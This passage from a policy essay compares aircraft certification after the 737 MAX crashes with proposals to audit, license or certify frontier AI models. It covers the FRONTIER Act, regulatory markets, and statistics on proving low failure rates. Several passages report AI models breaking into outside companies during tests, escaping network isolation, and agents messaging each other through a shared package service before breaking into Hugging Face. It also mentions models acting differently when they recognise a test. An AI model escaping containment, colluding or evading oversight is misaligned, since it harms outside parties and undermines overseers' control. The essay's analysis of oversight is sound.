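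They grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much confidence the results deserve. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Level 1 matches best practice in early 2026, and the authors recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. Level 2 is their near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors would get more confidential information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole organisation. At Level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

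The 737 MAX case mainly supports auditing at the higher levels. The FAA's engineers went wrong because they relied on Boeing's description of MCAS, and a Level 1 auditor would rely on a developer's description in much the same way.

### A market for private regulators

Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, had already used the 737 MAX crashes to argue for a larger private role in regulation. Jack Clark was then at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield at the University of Toronto. They thought governments moved too slowly and had too little money to regulate AI well. In 2017 the entire budget of the US National Science Foundation was about $6 billion, while Google's parent company spent $16.5 billion on research and development. They proposed attracting private money and talent into regulation.

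In the market they propose, a government decides what regulation has to achieve. It then licenses private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, and requires AI developers to buy services from one. The private regulators work out how to reach the government's goal and compete for customers. The government supervises them and the market as a whole.

Clark and Hadfield apply the idea to commercial drones, which an attacker could endanger by feeding their AI deceptive inputs. A government could set a maximum rate of accidents from such attacks and let the private regulators choose how to meet it. One regulator might test each drone's software with thousands of deceptive inputs, while another might require a backup system that doesn't use AI. A regulator that met the goal more cheaply would attract more customers, and so have a reason to invest in better methods.

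This differs from self-regulation because the government sets the goal. Companies that regulate themselves may respond to political pressure, but they have no formal duty to answer to the public.

Clark and Hadfield examine four cases in which governments already share regulation with private bodies. They find two encouraging: private certifiers of medical devices and the approved regulators of legal services in the United Kingdom. They treat the other two, the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the 737 MAX, as warnings. The aircraft is their example of what can go wrong when a government hands over regulatory work and supervises it badly, not simple proof that private regulators are needed.

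### What the 96 percent and the 4 percent measure

Brundage and colleagues say that Boeing certified 96 percent of the aircraft's parts. Clark and Hadfield say that the FAA oversaw 4 percent of delegated personnel in fiscal 2014. Although these figures add up to 100, they don't show how Boeing and the FAA divided the work of checking the aircraft, because the first is a share of parts and the second is a share of people. The second figure also covers a single year, which ended about 18 months before Boeing redesigned MCAS.

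The House committee's count of certification plans is a better guide because it covers the 737 MAX at known dates. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 87 percent of the plans. But this figure gives every plan equal weight, regardless of its importance. A count of parts has the same weakness, and a few lines of new requirements for MCAS would barely change it.

These percentages do not show that delegation caused the failure. The FAA had originally kept approval of the stabilizer safety analysis, and its engineers still did not learn how powerful MCAS had become.

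The better argument for auditors is that people at Boeing knew things they did not pass on, above all the catastrophic result of the 2012 simulator session. An auditor with the right to read Boeing's internal documents might have found that result, and would have had less to lose than Boeing's employees by reporting it. But the FAA could have asked for those documents too. Auditors would also have needed the time and expertise to recognise the importance of one simulator session among the records of a large project.

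### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays may end up in much the same position as Boeing's delegated staff, even if the auditor is a separate company. Credit rating agencies had a similar problem. They judge how likely a bond is to be repaid, and the company that issues the bond usually pays for the rating. Before 2008, a strict agency risked losing customers to a more lenient one, and the agencies gave their highest ratings to many securities backed by risky mortgages. Those securities then lost much of their value.

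This is a serious problem for a regulatory market, whose main advantage is supposed to be competition. A private regulator can win customers by finding a better way to make AI safe, but also by requiring less of them. Clark and Hadfield recognise the risk that private regulators will collude with the companies they regulate, and they rely on the design of the market to control it. The government has to measure whether private regulators are achieving its goal and remove the licences of those that are not. That is easier when failures are frequent. A lenient regulator of drones would soon have a record of accidents, but a regulator that was lenient about biological weapons might look as good as its competitors until a disaster happened.

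Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties to developers, and that people moving between the two have to wait before starting their new job. They also propose standard contracts, which would make it harder for a company to shop around for a favourable auditor. Under government-approved standards, a non-profit body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Its model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American public companies.

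Disclosure and waiting periods would deal with the ties of particular people but do little about an auditor's need to be hired again. That need could be acute in AI, where there are only a handful of frontier developers and an auditor that lost one as a client might lose a large part of its income. The most important protection may therefore be a way of paying auditors that makes them less dependent on the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues say the industry should urgently explore such arrangements, but they leave open which to adopt. A regulator could, for example, collect a fee from every developer and assign the auditors itself, so that developers would still pay for audits but could not reward a lenient auditor with more work.

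### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill that would create a market of this kind. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argued for it a few weeks later in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification. He and Hadfield pointed out that if Boeing found a structural problem during testing, it would not decide alone whether the aircraft was ready to fly. That is true in law, but Boeing itself made most of the important judgements about MCAS.

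The more recent evidence for independent auditors is stronger. Anthropic's models broke into three outside companies during tests, and nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic found out months later, when a similar disclosure by OpenAI led it to review its records, and it chose to make the incidents public. A law that only required companies to report known incidents would not have revealed the break-ins any sooner, but an auditor reading the same records might have.

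The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for two kinds of outside check on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest companies would need both.

| | Compliance audit | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
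| Question | Does the company follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework and the company's practices good enough? |
| Who checks | A competent third party | An organisation licensed by the Commerce Department |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |

The compliance audit alone would not help much if the company had written a weak framework, a problem that independent verification is meant to address. The verifier would decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and would also have to consider models the company uses only internally. The bill defines catastrophic risk by the same casualty and damage thresholds as Anthropic's draft.

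To get a licence, an organisation would submit a plan of the tests and measures it intended to use. An Under Secretary of Commerce would have to find the plan adequate and the organisation independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the methods became obsolete or the organisation lost its independence. The same would apply if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless it had recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, favours this approach because Congress would not have to put detailed technical standards into law. Fathom likewise hopes that competing verifiers will improve their methods as the science advances. The drawback of this flexibility is that two verifiers could apply different tests to similar models.

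A verifier would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hold back bad news. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would respond to any recommendations, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether that response was enough. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. But the verifier could not stop a release, and a developer would not need its approval first, though it would under the MONITOR Act. Under the bill, later regulations would determine when a developer must correct a fault.

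#### How independent would the verifiers be?

The bill bars a developer from making a compliance auditor's pay depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The Under Secretary would write rules for the licensed verifiers on conflicts of interest and funding. Each developer would still choose its own verifier, and the section on verification sets no limit on how often the developer may switch. The Under Secretary could order a further assessment to check a verifier's findings, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent. These checks might expose a lenient verifier, but verifiers would still have a reason to be lenient because developers could replace them.

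Lawsuits would put little extra pressure on verifiers to be careful. If a model that a licensed verifier had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the verifier only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few organisations might be willing to do the work, since a single claim could bankrupt them. But this much protection leaves losing the licence as the main penalty for careless work.

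Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, welcomed the bill but argued that oversight begins too late without "truly independent verification" and records made at the time. The 737 MAX supports the point about records, because the certification records did not contain Boeing's reasoning about repeated activations of MCAS. A later auditor could not have examined that reasoning.

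#### Support and revision

On September 15, 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told lawmakers that the company supported parts of the bill, including the requirement for independent audits. This was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for third parties to assess developers' work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The July version had three sponsors from each party and went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

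Trahan published a summary of a revised version on November 19 and promised the full text later, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The revision appears to have no Republican sponsor. In a release on Capitol Releases, the sponsors had presented the original July bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". The revised version would instead leave stronger state laws in force, according to Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the three bills.

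The revision also gives more attention to the office that would license the verifiers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the July bill created the position of Under Secretary in one line of its definitions. Yet that official would have had 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers and the minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. The revised version would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

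## The case that aircraft certification is the wrong model for AI

Opponents of an aviation-style regime object to it for different reasons. Some scholars doubt that a regulator can yet see and measure enough to decide whether an AI system should be approved. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, thinks that tests before release reveal too little about a general-purpose system, however well they are run. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, worries mostly about delay. A faster review would partly meet Sacks's objection but would not address Stoica's.

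### What an approval gate depends on

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI*, asked whether the way the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates new drugs would suit frontier models. The FDA, like the FAA, practises approval regulation, in which a company must test its product before the regulator decides whether to approve it.

This works for drugs because several conditions hold. The FDA has a definite thing to approve, the molecule. It knows which companies are developing drugs and can see whether they run the required trials. Selling an unapproved drug in secret is difficult, partly because insurers pay only for listed products. Researchers know from long experience what tends to go wrong, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often it will happen. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI meets these conditions yet.

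#### Defining the product

Once a developer releases a model, other companies can train it further on their own data or build it into software that gives it new tools. Either change can make it more dangerous. A regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product that needs its own approval, and whether a model built almost exactly like an approved one counts as new. The companies that make these changes may also know too little about the original model to test the result properly.

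The same problem weakens the evidence that a regulator collects after approval. The FDA can pool reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same drug. Reports about an AI model are much harder to combine when customers have modified it in hundreds of ways.

Aviation has a milder form of this difficulty. The FAA has rules for deciding how much of a modified aircraft to re-examine, and under those rules the review of the 737 MAX did not cover the angle-of-attack sensors. Ball (2025) and his co-author, Ketan Ramakrishnan, would avoid the problem by regulating large AI developers as companies, rather than regulating particular models or uses. That would be closer to the auditors' position than to type certification, since nobody would need to decide where one model ends and the next begins.

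#### Harms that nobody can list

Carpenter and Ezell draw on the economist Frank Knight, who described situations in which people can list the possible events but cannot put probabilities on them. They think AI may be worse, because nobody has thought of some of the possible events. Testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, supervisors' stress tests of financial institutions did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

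*White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, published by the free-market American Enterprise Institute in May 2026, uses this uncertainty to argue against any government certificate. Developers have full access to their own models but still cannot predict or eliminate hallucinations, which are false statements that sound confident. On this view, an official finding that a model is safe would give the public a false sense of security.

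Under that argument, a certificate would have to guarantee more than it does in aviation. The FAA approves aircraft knowing that parts of them will fail, and requires that no single failure bring the aircraft down. A model that invents a legal citation could likewise be safe enough to release if it could not help anyone build a weapon. Carpenter and Ezell raise a more serious difficulty. The FAA's method starts with engineers listing the ways a function can fail, and nobody knows how complete such a list would be for an AI model.

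Part of their case applies to drugs more than to aircraft. They consider the lack of large samples and well-defined risks perhaps the most important obstacle to an FDA for AI. But the FAA does not have large samples of crashes either. It relies on engineering analysis and on tests of parts and systems, so an AI regulator that followed its example would need an understanding of how the product works, not the equivalent of a clinical trial with thousands of patients, and that understanding may be harder to get.

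Carpenter and Ezell also warn against overreacting to uncertainty. Being able to imagine an AI system ending the world does not by itself justify the strictest possible rule, and a regulator that considers the worst case should also consider how people would respond to it.

#### Risks that spread

A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused and harms nobody. An AI model can be dangerous even before release, because a thief could copy the weights or another laboratory could build something similar. Salvador's training authorisation was meant to address this danger.

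The danger can also cross borders. A laboratory in a country with weaker rules could release a model that an American regulator would have blocked, and those rules might attract developers and data centres. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think agreement between countries on minimum rules is far more necessary for AI than for drugs. An American airline cannot put a foreign airliner into service without the FAA's approval, but anyone with suitable computers can download a foreign model whose developer has published the weights.

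They also rank enforcement among the greatest obstacles. Even the FDA struggles to get companies to keep their promises. Five years after the drug approvals of 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies. Governments had nothing for AI developers comparable to bank supervision. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and banks send regulators hundreds of indicators every quarter.

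#### When approval might work

Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that approval regulation for AI is impossible. Some of the conditions for it could develop on their own. If training a frontier model remains expensive, a regulator will have few developers to supervise and could monitor the data centres they need for their largest training runs. Researchers may also find better tests. The law could create other conditions, as it partly did for drugs. One reason the FDA can see drug trials is that the law requires drugs under study to be registered.

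A 1906 law let the federal government inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but the FDA did not review drugs before sale until the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that a drug worked until 1962. Carpenter and Ezell think regulators could use lighter rules for AI, such as registration and incident reporting, to learn what a later approval process should require. Amodei hoped to learn the same kind of thing from transparency laws.

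They concede that this gradual approach has a serious flaw. Drug regulators learned from disasters that killed around a hundred people, and the country could recover from those. If the worst AI risks materialise first, regulators may have no chance to learn from them. Their argument gives good reason to expect an early gate to work badly, but it does not show that waiting would be safer.

### Stoica's case for judging conduct

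Stoica (2026), in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, argues against centring regulation on tests before release. He wrote in May, a few weeks before Amodei's essay, when the Trump administration was considering requiring approval for new models. Everyone is capable of committing a crime, he says, yet governments do not lock everyone up as a precaution. They prohibit harmful acts, make people liable for damage and investigate what went wrong. He wants them to treat AI the same way.

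Stoica's main argument is that to certify a general-purpose model in advance, a regulator would have to foresee every harmful task, tool and setting, including tools not yet invented at the time of the test. He considers this practically impossible, because people may ask such a model to do almost anything, with many tools and in many settings. He makes a similar criticism of the European Union's AI Act, under which developers of "high-risk" systems must show before sale that these systems meet requirements based on their intended purpose.

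He proposes an "AI Safety Management System" in place of certification at a single moment. Independent assessors would continuously evaluate how systems behave in the real world. Anything illegal for a person would also be illegal for an AI system to do or help someone do, but regulation would go no further. Obligations would grow with a system's impact, its autonomy and the number of people exposed to it. Companies that monitored their systems in good faith, disclosed incidents and fixed faults quickly would get some legal protection.

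Stoica has a commercial interest in how AI is regulated. He is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, co-founder and executive chairman of Arena, Databricks and Anyscale, and co-founder of Conviva. Arena ranks AI models by comparing them with one another, so a law requiring continuous evaluation could bring it business. Databricks and Anyscale sell software for building and running AI systems, and strict certification before release might slow their customers down. These interests are a reason to examine his proposal closely, but they don't affect whether a regulator can foresee every use of a model.

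He is probably right that it cannot. But a regulator could approve a model for a limited set of tools and uses, as Salvador's deployment card would, and require new tests before the developer extended them. Stoica would keep testing and certification before release as a "baseline", so he and Amodei disagree partly about how much to rely on them.

The contrast with aviation is also smaller than it seems. *Aircraft Certification* (Sovero, 2026) notes that the FAA oversees the production and airworthiness of aircraft as well as their design. Stoica's term also comes from aviation, where the FAA requires airlines to run safety management systems, which are formal programmes for finding and reducing hazards.

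The 737 MAX shows that oversight in service may not make up for a failed check before release. The FAA warned pilots after the first crash but grounded the aircraft only after the second.

Continuous oversight works best when a minor incident comes before a major one. The MAX had such an incident the night before the first crash, but the captain's report was incomplete. Stoica's protection for companies that disclose incidents is a sensible response to incomplete reporting. It would help less with a biological weapon, because the first clear sign of a model's role might be an outbreak, or with a model whose weights are public, because no regulator can withdraw the copies.

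His comparison with people also fails here, because governments restrict some dangerous capabilities before anyone misuses them, for example by controlling who may buy explosives. A rule that covered only acts already illegal for a person would let a developer release a dangerous model and wait to see what its users did.

### Speed and the race with China

Type certification can take many years. *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA certified the MAX 7, a smaller version of the 737 MAX, in August 2026 after more than eight years, and that Boeing's 777X is more than five years behind its original schedule. Those figures include time Boeing spent on its own problems, so they overstate how much delay the regulator causes. Still, the US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, fears that slow certification is discouraging new aircraft and could put the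 country behind China. In June the FAA proposed writing its most frequently granted exemptions and special conditions into the general rules so that it would not have to repeat the work for each design.

Sacks, an AI investor who used to be Trump's "AI czar" and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, makes the same argument about AI. In August 2026, during a public dispute over Amodei's views on regulation, he wrote that an agency of this kind would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. He argued that models would wait in line for testing and approval, while China would not accept the same constraints. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports the exchange.

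In June, Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. If he is right, a review as long as a typical drug review would use up the whole lead.

In July Sacks cited Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, as an example. Arena, Stoica's company, ranked it above the leading American models in blind tests of front-end coding (building what users see on a website), and it cost roughly 40 percent less. Sacks said that federal approval before release was "how you lose the AI race". Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) treats the remark as a possible direct response to Anthropic's proposal. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, and no American regulator could prevent that. An American approval requirement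 would therefore hold back American developers without reducing the risk from models like Kimi K3.

How much an approval requirement slows research depends on what it covers. If it covers only public release, the developer loses revenue and its customers wait, but it can keep training its next model while the regulator examines the last one. A rule that also covered training or internal use, as Salvador's proposal and the SAFE AI Act draft would in different ways, could slow research. Moving abroad would not necessarily let a company avoid the rule, because a rule that applied to models sold in the United States would apply wherever the company trained them. Foreign aircraft manufacturers seek the FAA's approval for the same reason.

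#### The gate that already exists

The best reply to Sacks is that the US government already delays models, without any published standard. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, describes the case of Anthropic's model Fable 5. On June 12, 2026, the government restricted the model's export after another company found a way around its safeguards and told officials. Anthropic suspended access worldwide. The government later lifted the restriction without explaining what had made the model safe, and it took no such action against an OpenAI model that Sexton considers similarly capable. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) quotes an executive order that Trump signed ten days before the restriction, which authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing".

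Sexton argues that unpredictable decisions like this also slow innovation, and that a mandatory review with known rules would be an improvement. He concedes that developers release models every few months while agencies can take years to act. He also wants Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $15 million to at least $100 million a year, which suggests that a quick mandatory review would need far more staff than the government now has.

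Londoño (2026), who opposes approval regimes, supports part of this reply. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, he calls FDA-style approval "deeply flawed" for a technology that moves so fast. Yet he thinks a process set by Congress would at least give companies public reasons, a chance to appeal and some idea of what to expect. He does not endorse a licence and wants a law confined to significant risks. Sacks could accept the criticism of the Fable 5 decision and still argue that the power should be removed rather than made permanent.

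The episode also raises an objection about political favouritism. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, points to a Supreme Court decision in June that left every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House, so an AI regulator could favour the president's friends. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, would instead have an independent board write standards and auditors check companies against them, as in accounting. The FAA, as part of the Department of Transportation, also answers to the president, but its detailed written rules make it harder to refuse a certificate for political reasons. An AI regulator without such rules could show favouritism more easily.

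### Four questions of fact

The supporters of a gate, the supporters of auditors and the sceptics disagree partly about how much delay to accept for safety. They also disagree about four questions that evidence could help settle.

The case against the aircraft model depends partly on whether anyone has written standards specific enough for two competent examiners to reach the same verdict on an AI model. A fair certification requirement needs such standards, whereas auditors can begin by checking a developer against its own policies. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, analyzed a proposal that OpenAI published shortly before Amodei's essay and found that the proposal left the measurement methods, thresholds and assessor institutions mostly still to be built.

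Test results can also go out of date. If a model and the tools around it change every few weeks, a certificate will soon describe a product that no longer exists, and Stoica's continuous evaluation or frequent audits will make more sense.

It also matters whether outsiders can get enough access to find what a developer has missed, and whether anyone can then refuse the model. Sacks's objection depends on how long the review takes. A few weeks would use up little of a six-month lead.

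Finally, it is unclear whether investigators can count the harms that AI causes and trace them to a particular model. A regulator needs that information to learn whether its standards work. Stoica's alternative depends on it even more, because nobody can hold a company responsible for a harm without first showing that its model caused it.

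## Is there a standard to certify an AI model against?

No public document yet specifies how safe an AI model has to be, and what evidence will show it, as precisely as an airworthiness rule does for an aircraft. Airworthiness rules are precise enough that when Boeing and the FAA disagree about a result, both know what would settle the matter. The most useful one to compare with AI is section 25.1309 of Part 25, which covers aircraft systems in general. It deals with failures too rare for engineers to measure in tests, and the hazard categories that Boeing assigned to MCAS come from it.

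### The one-in-a-billion target

Under Section 25.1309, failures with worse effects must be rarer. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on how to comply, gives numbers for how rare they must be, as averages per flight hour over the working lives of all aircraft of the type.

| Class of failure | Effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
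| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or much more work, possibly with injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or death or serious injury for a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

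A catastrophic failure must be improbable, and, with rare exceptions, no single failure may bring the aircraft down, however reliable the part that fails.

The figure of one in a billion comes from Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that faulty systems caused roughly a tenth of them. They therefore wanted Concorde's systems to cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. Adding up every hazard on the aircraft was impractical, so they assumed that it had no more than 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the total, which came to one in a billion. The FAA adopted the same number in 1982 and has kept it because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. The division was rough, but it started from an estimated accident rate, and nobody has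 an equivalent figure for AI models.

Engineers reach such small probabilities by combining larger ones. In a fault tree, they start from a catastrophic event and work down through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose two sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the aircraft is in danger only if both fail in the same hour. If the failures are independent, the probability is one in 10 billion, and engineers can establish it by testing sensors for a practical length of time. The calculation no longer holds if one event can disable both sensors, so engineers also look for common causes, such as a shared power supply or a mechanic making the same mistake on both.

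Software needs different treatment because it does not wear out. Its faults are present from the start and appear only when a particular input triggers them. The FAA acknowledges that engineers cannot test a complex system exhaustively, since they may be unable even to list all its possible states, so it accepts disciplined development instead. Engineers write down what the software must do, check that those requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them, with more rigour where a failure would be more serious. The industry document DO-178 describes this process for software.

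### What failure-free hours can prove

No manufacturer could demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion by flying the aircraft. If a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability of completing *n* hours without a failure is e^(−λn). Testers who see no failure in that time can reject, with 95 percent confidence, any rate that would have produced that result less than 5 percent of the time. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives the cutoff, λ = ln 20 ÷ n, or about 3/n.

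A thousand hours without a failure therefore show only that the rate is probably below 3 per 1,000 hours. To show that it is below one per billion hours, testers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years of continuous flight. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would still take 342 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) took a stricter target, one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, and calculated how long testers would wait on average to see a single software failure. The wait would be more than 1.1 million years with one copy of the system running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

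Repairing faults as testers find them does not shorten the testing enough. In an earlier experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, one program gave a wrong result on 98 percent of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

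Engineers also can't rely on redundancy in software as they do in hardware, because people who solve the same problem tend to make mistakes in the same places. Three separately written programs could vote on each result, so that two correct programs would outvote one that erred. Suppose each program fails once in a million runs and the system runs once a second. If their errors are independent, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. If not, it could fail as often as once in 100 hours. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

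Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either lower the target or stop trying to establish it by experiment. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise found that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". The FAA has kept the target and relies on how engineers design the system as well as on how it performs in tests.

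### The same sum for an AI model

Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 prompts and finds no dangerous answers. By the same formula, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the model gives a dangerous answer to fewer than 3 prompts in 10,000. If people use the model a billion times a day, there could still be up to 300,000 dangerous answers daily.

A developer can run many more tests than an aircraft manufacturer. Three billion clean trials would bring the limit down to one in a billion, and at that level of use a model handles that many prompts in three days. Butler and Finelli noted a similar exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in service but that testers can run quickly. But a person or another program has to judge every answer. If the judge always overlooks a particular kind of dangerous answer, the calculated limit does not cover that kind.

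The limit also holds only if the tests resemble real use. A safety team's prompts may look nothing like what customers later ask, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Attackers make the mismatch worse. An attacker can try thousands of wordings, find one that gets past the safeguards and publish it, and anyone can then trigger a failure that was otherwise very rare. Deliberate misuse is a large part of what AI developers are trying to prevent, but Section 25.1309 offers little help with it, because the FAA's guidance on the section excludes sabotage and other intentional acts from the external events an engineer has to consider.

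Even a reliable count of failures would not show how serious they were. An aviation engineer can classify a failure by its effect on the aircraft and the people in it, but the effect of a model's answer depends on who asked and what they do with it. For example, the same paragraph about a toxin might help a student pass an exam or help someone commit a poisoning.

Developers partly avoid these problems by testing what a model can do instead of how often it fails. A single success can show that a model has an ability, such as breaking into a well-defended computer system. Failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because a better prompt or better tools might have brought it out. Anthropic faced this difficulty when it tested Claude Opus 4 against the weapons threshold.

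### Why engineers cannot yet argue from a model's parts

Aircraft engineers make up for the limits of testing by reasoning from parts whose functions are known. The parts of a large language model are billions of numerical weights, which training adjusts automatically until the model performs well. No one writes requirements for individual weights or can predict which ones will affect whether the model refuses a dangerous request.

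Researchers have linked some patterns inside models to particular concepts, but they cannot yet divide a whole model into parts and give each one a function, a list of ways it can fail and a failure rate. An engineer therefore has little to put in a fault tree. Disciplined development is also hard to check, because a reviewer can trace a requirement to the code that meets it in conventional software but cannot find where a trained model learned to refuse.

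Complicated software may still fail in only a few ways that matter. The FAA gives the example of a system that warns pilots of windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Such a system might, for instance, give a false alert or no alert. Engineers can design the rest of the aircraft to cope with those failures without understanding every detail of the software. Aviation regulators have only begun to write rules for machine learning, but they might treat a neural network with one narrow task similarly. A general-purpose model has no comparably short list of important failures, because it writes code, gives medical advice and operates other software.

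A second model makes a poor backup. Two copies of the same model make the same mistakes, and models trained separately on similar text may have many mistakes in common, as the separately written programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

#### Protection around the model

A more promising approach is to assume that the model may do almost anything and to build protection around it. The FAA accepts a version of this for components too complex to analyse fully. Engineers can assume that every fault leads to the bad outcome and choose a design that tolerates it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a similar approach. The company trains its models to behave as intended, but also limits what they can reach, blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors what they do. If one layer fails, another should prevent the harm or reveal it in time.

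On September 20, a model in training at OpenAI got past the first layer of protection by exploiting a badly configured part of the network, and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The second layer, monitoring software, noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

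An incident in July looks like a common-cause failure. During a test, OpenAI's models were meant to have no internet access, and the separate agents were meant to have no contact with one another. Both barriers failed through one internal service for storing software packages. The agents used it to leave each other messages and to reach the internet, and then broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An engineer who had multiplied the two barriers' failure rates together, as in a fault tree, would have badly underestimated the risk of both failing.

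After the September incident, OpenAI added blocks at two independent layers. This is recognisably the method of section 25.1309, but the chance of both layers failing is harder to calculate because a capable model working towards a goal, unlike a faulty sensor, may try one route after another until it finds a weakness that the layers share.

### What AI has instead of a standard

Apart from a classified US government benchmark, a regulator who wanted to certify an AI model in late 2026 would have to work from company policies, a European code and a method of argument borrowed from other industries.

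#### Company thresholds

The thresholds in developers' safety frameworks look most like the FAA's severity classes, because a more dangerous capability calls for stronger protection. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to release a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also commits to sufficiently minimizing the risks during development.

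Reaching a threshold does not mean the model has failed. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing every stage. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company responded with stronger safeguards for the release. That is acceptable, since an aircraft with a more dangerous failure mode also gets more protection before it flies.

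A model fails only if its safeguards are insufficient, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three companies' early policies. All three set conditions for halting development or release, and all three allowed the company to revise the policy as it learned more.

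An aircraft's certification basis stays fixed from the date of the application. AI developers can revise their own safety rules, which is sensible in a young field but removes that protection. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that, two weeks before placing Astra in its highest category, OpenAI had said it was rewriting its safety rules. The new rules may well be stricter, but Boeing could not have made Part 25 either stricter or looser while the FAA was examining the 737 MAX.

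#### The European code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI applies to more than one company. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. A developer that signs the chapter agrees to set criteria for acceptable risk, judge each model against them, and not go ahead with a model whose risks are unacceptable. It also agrees to report its reasoning to the Commission.

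A model can therefore fail under the code, but the developer writes the criteria, so the same model could pass at one company and fail at another without either breaking its promises. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) explained how its practices matched the code and a California law, and said its own Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. The code may make companies' reasoning easier to compare, which could help somebody write common criteria later.

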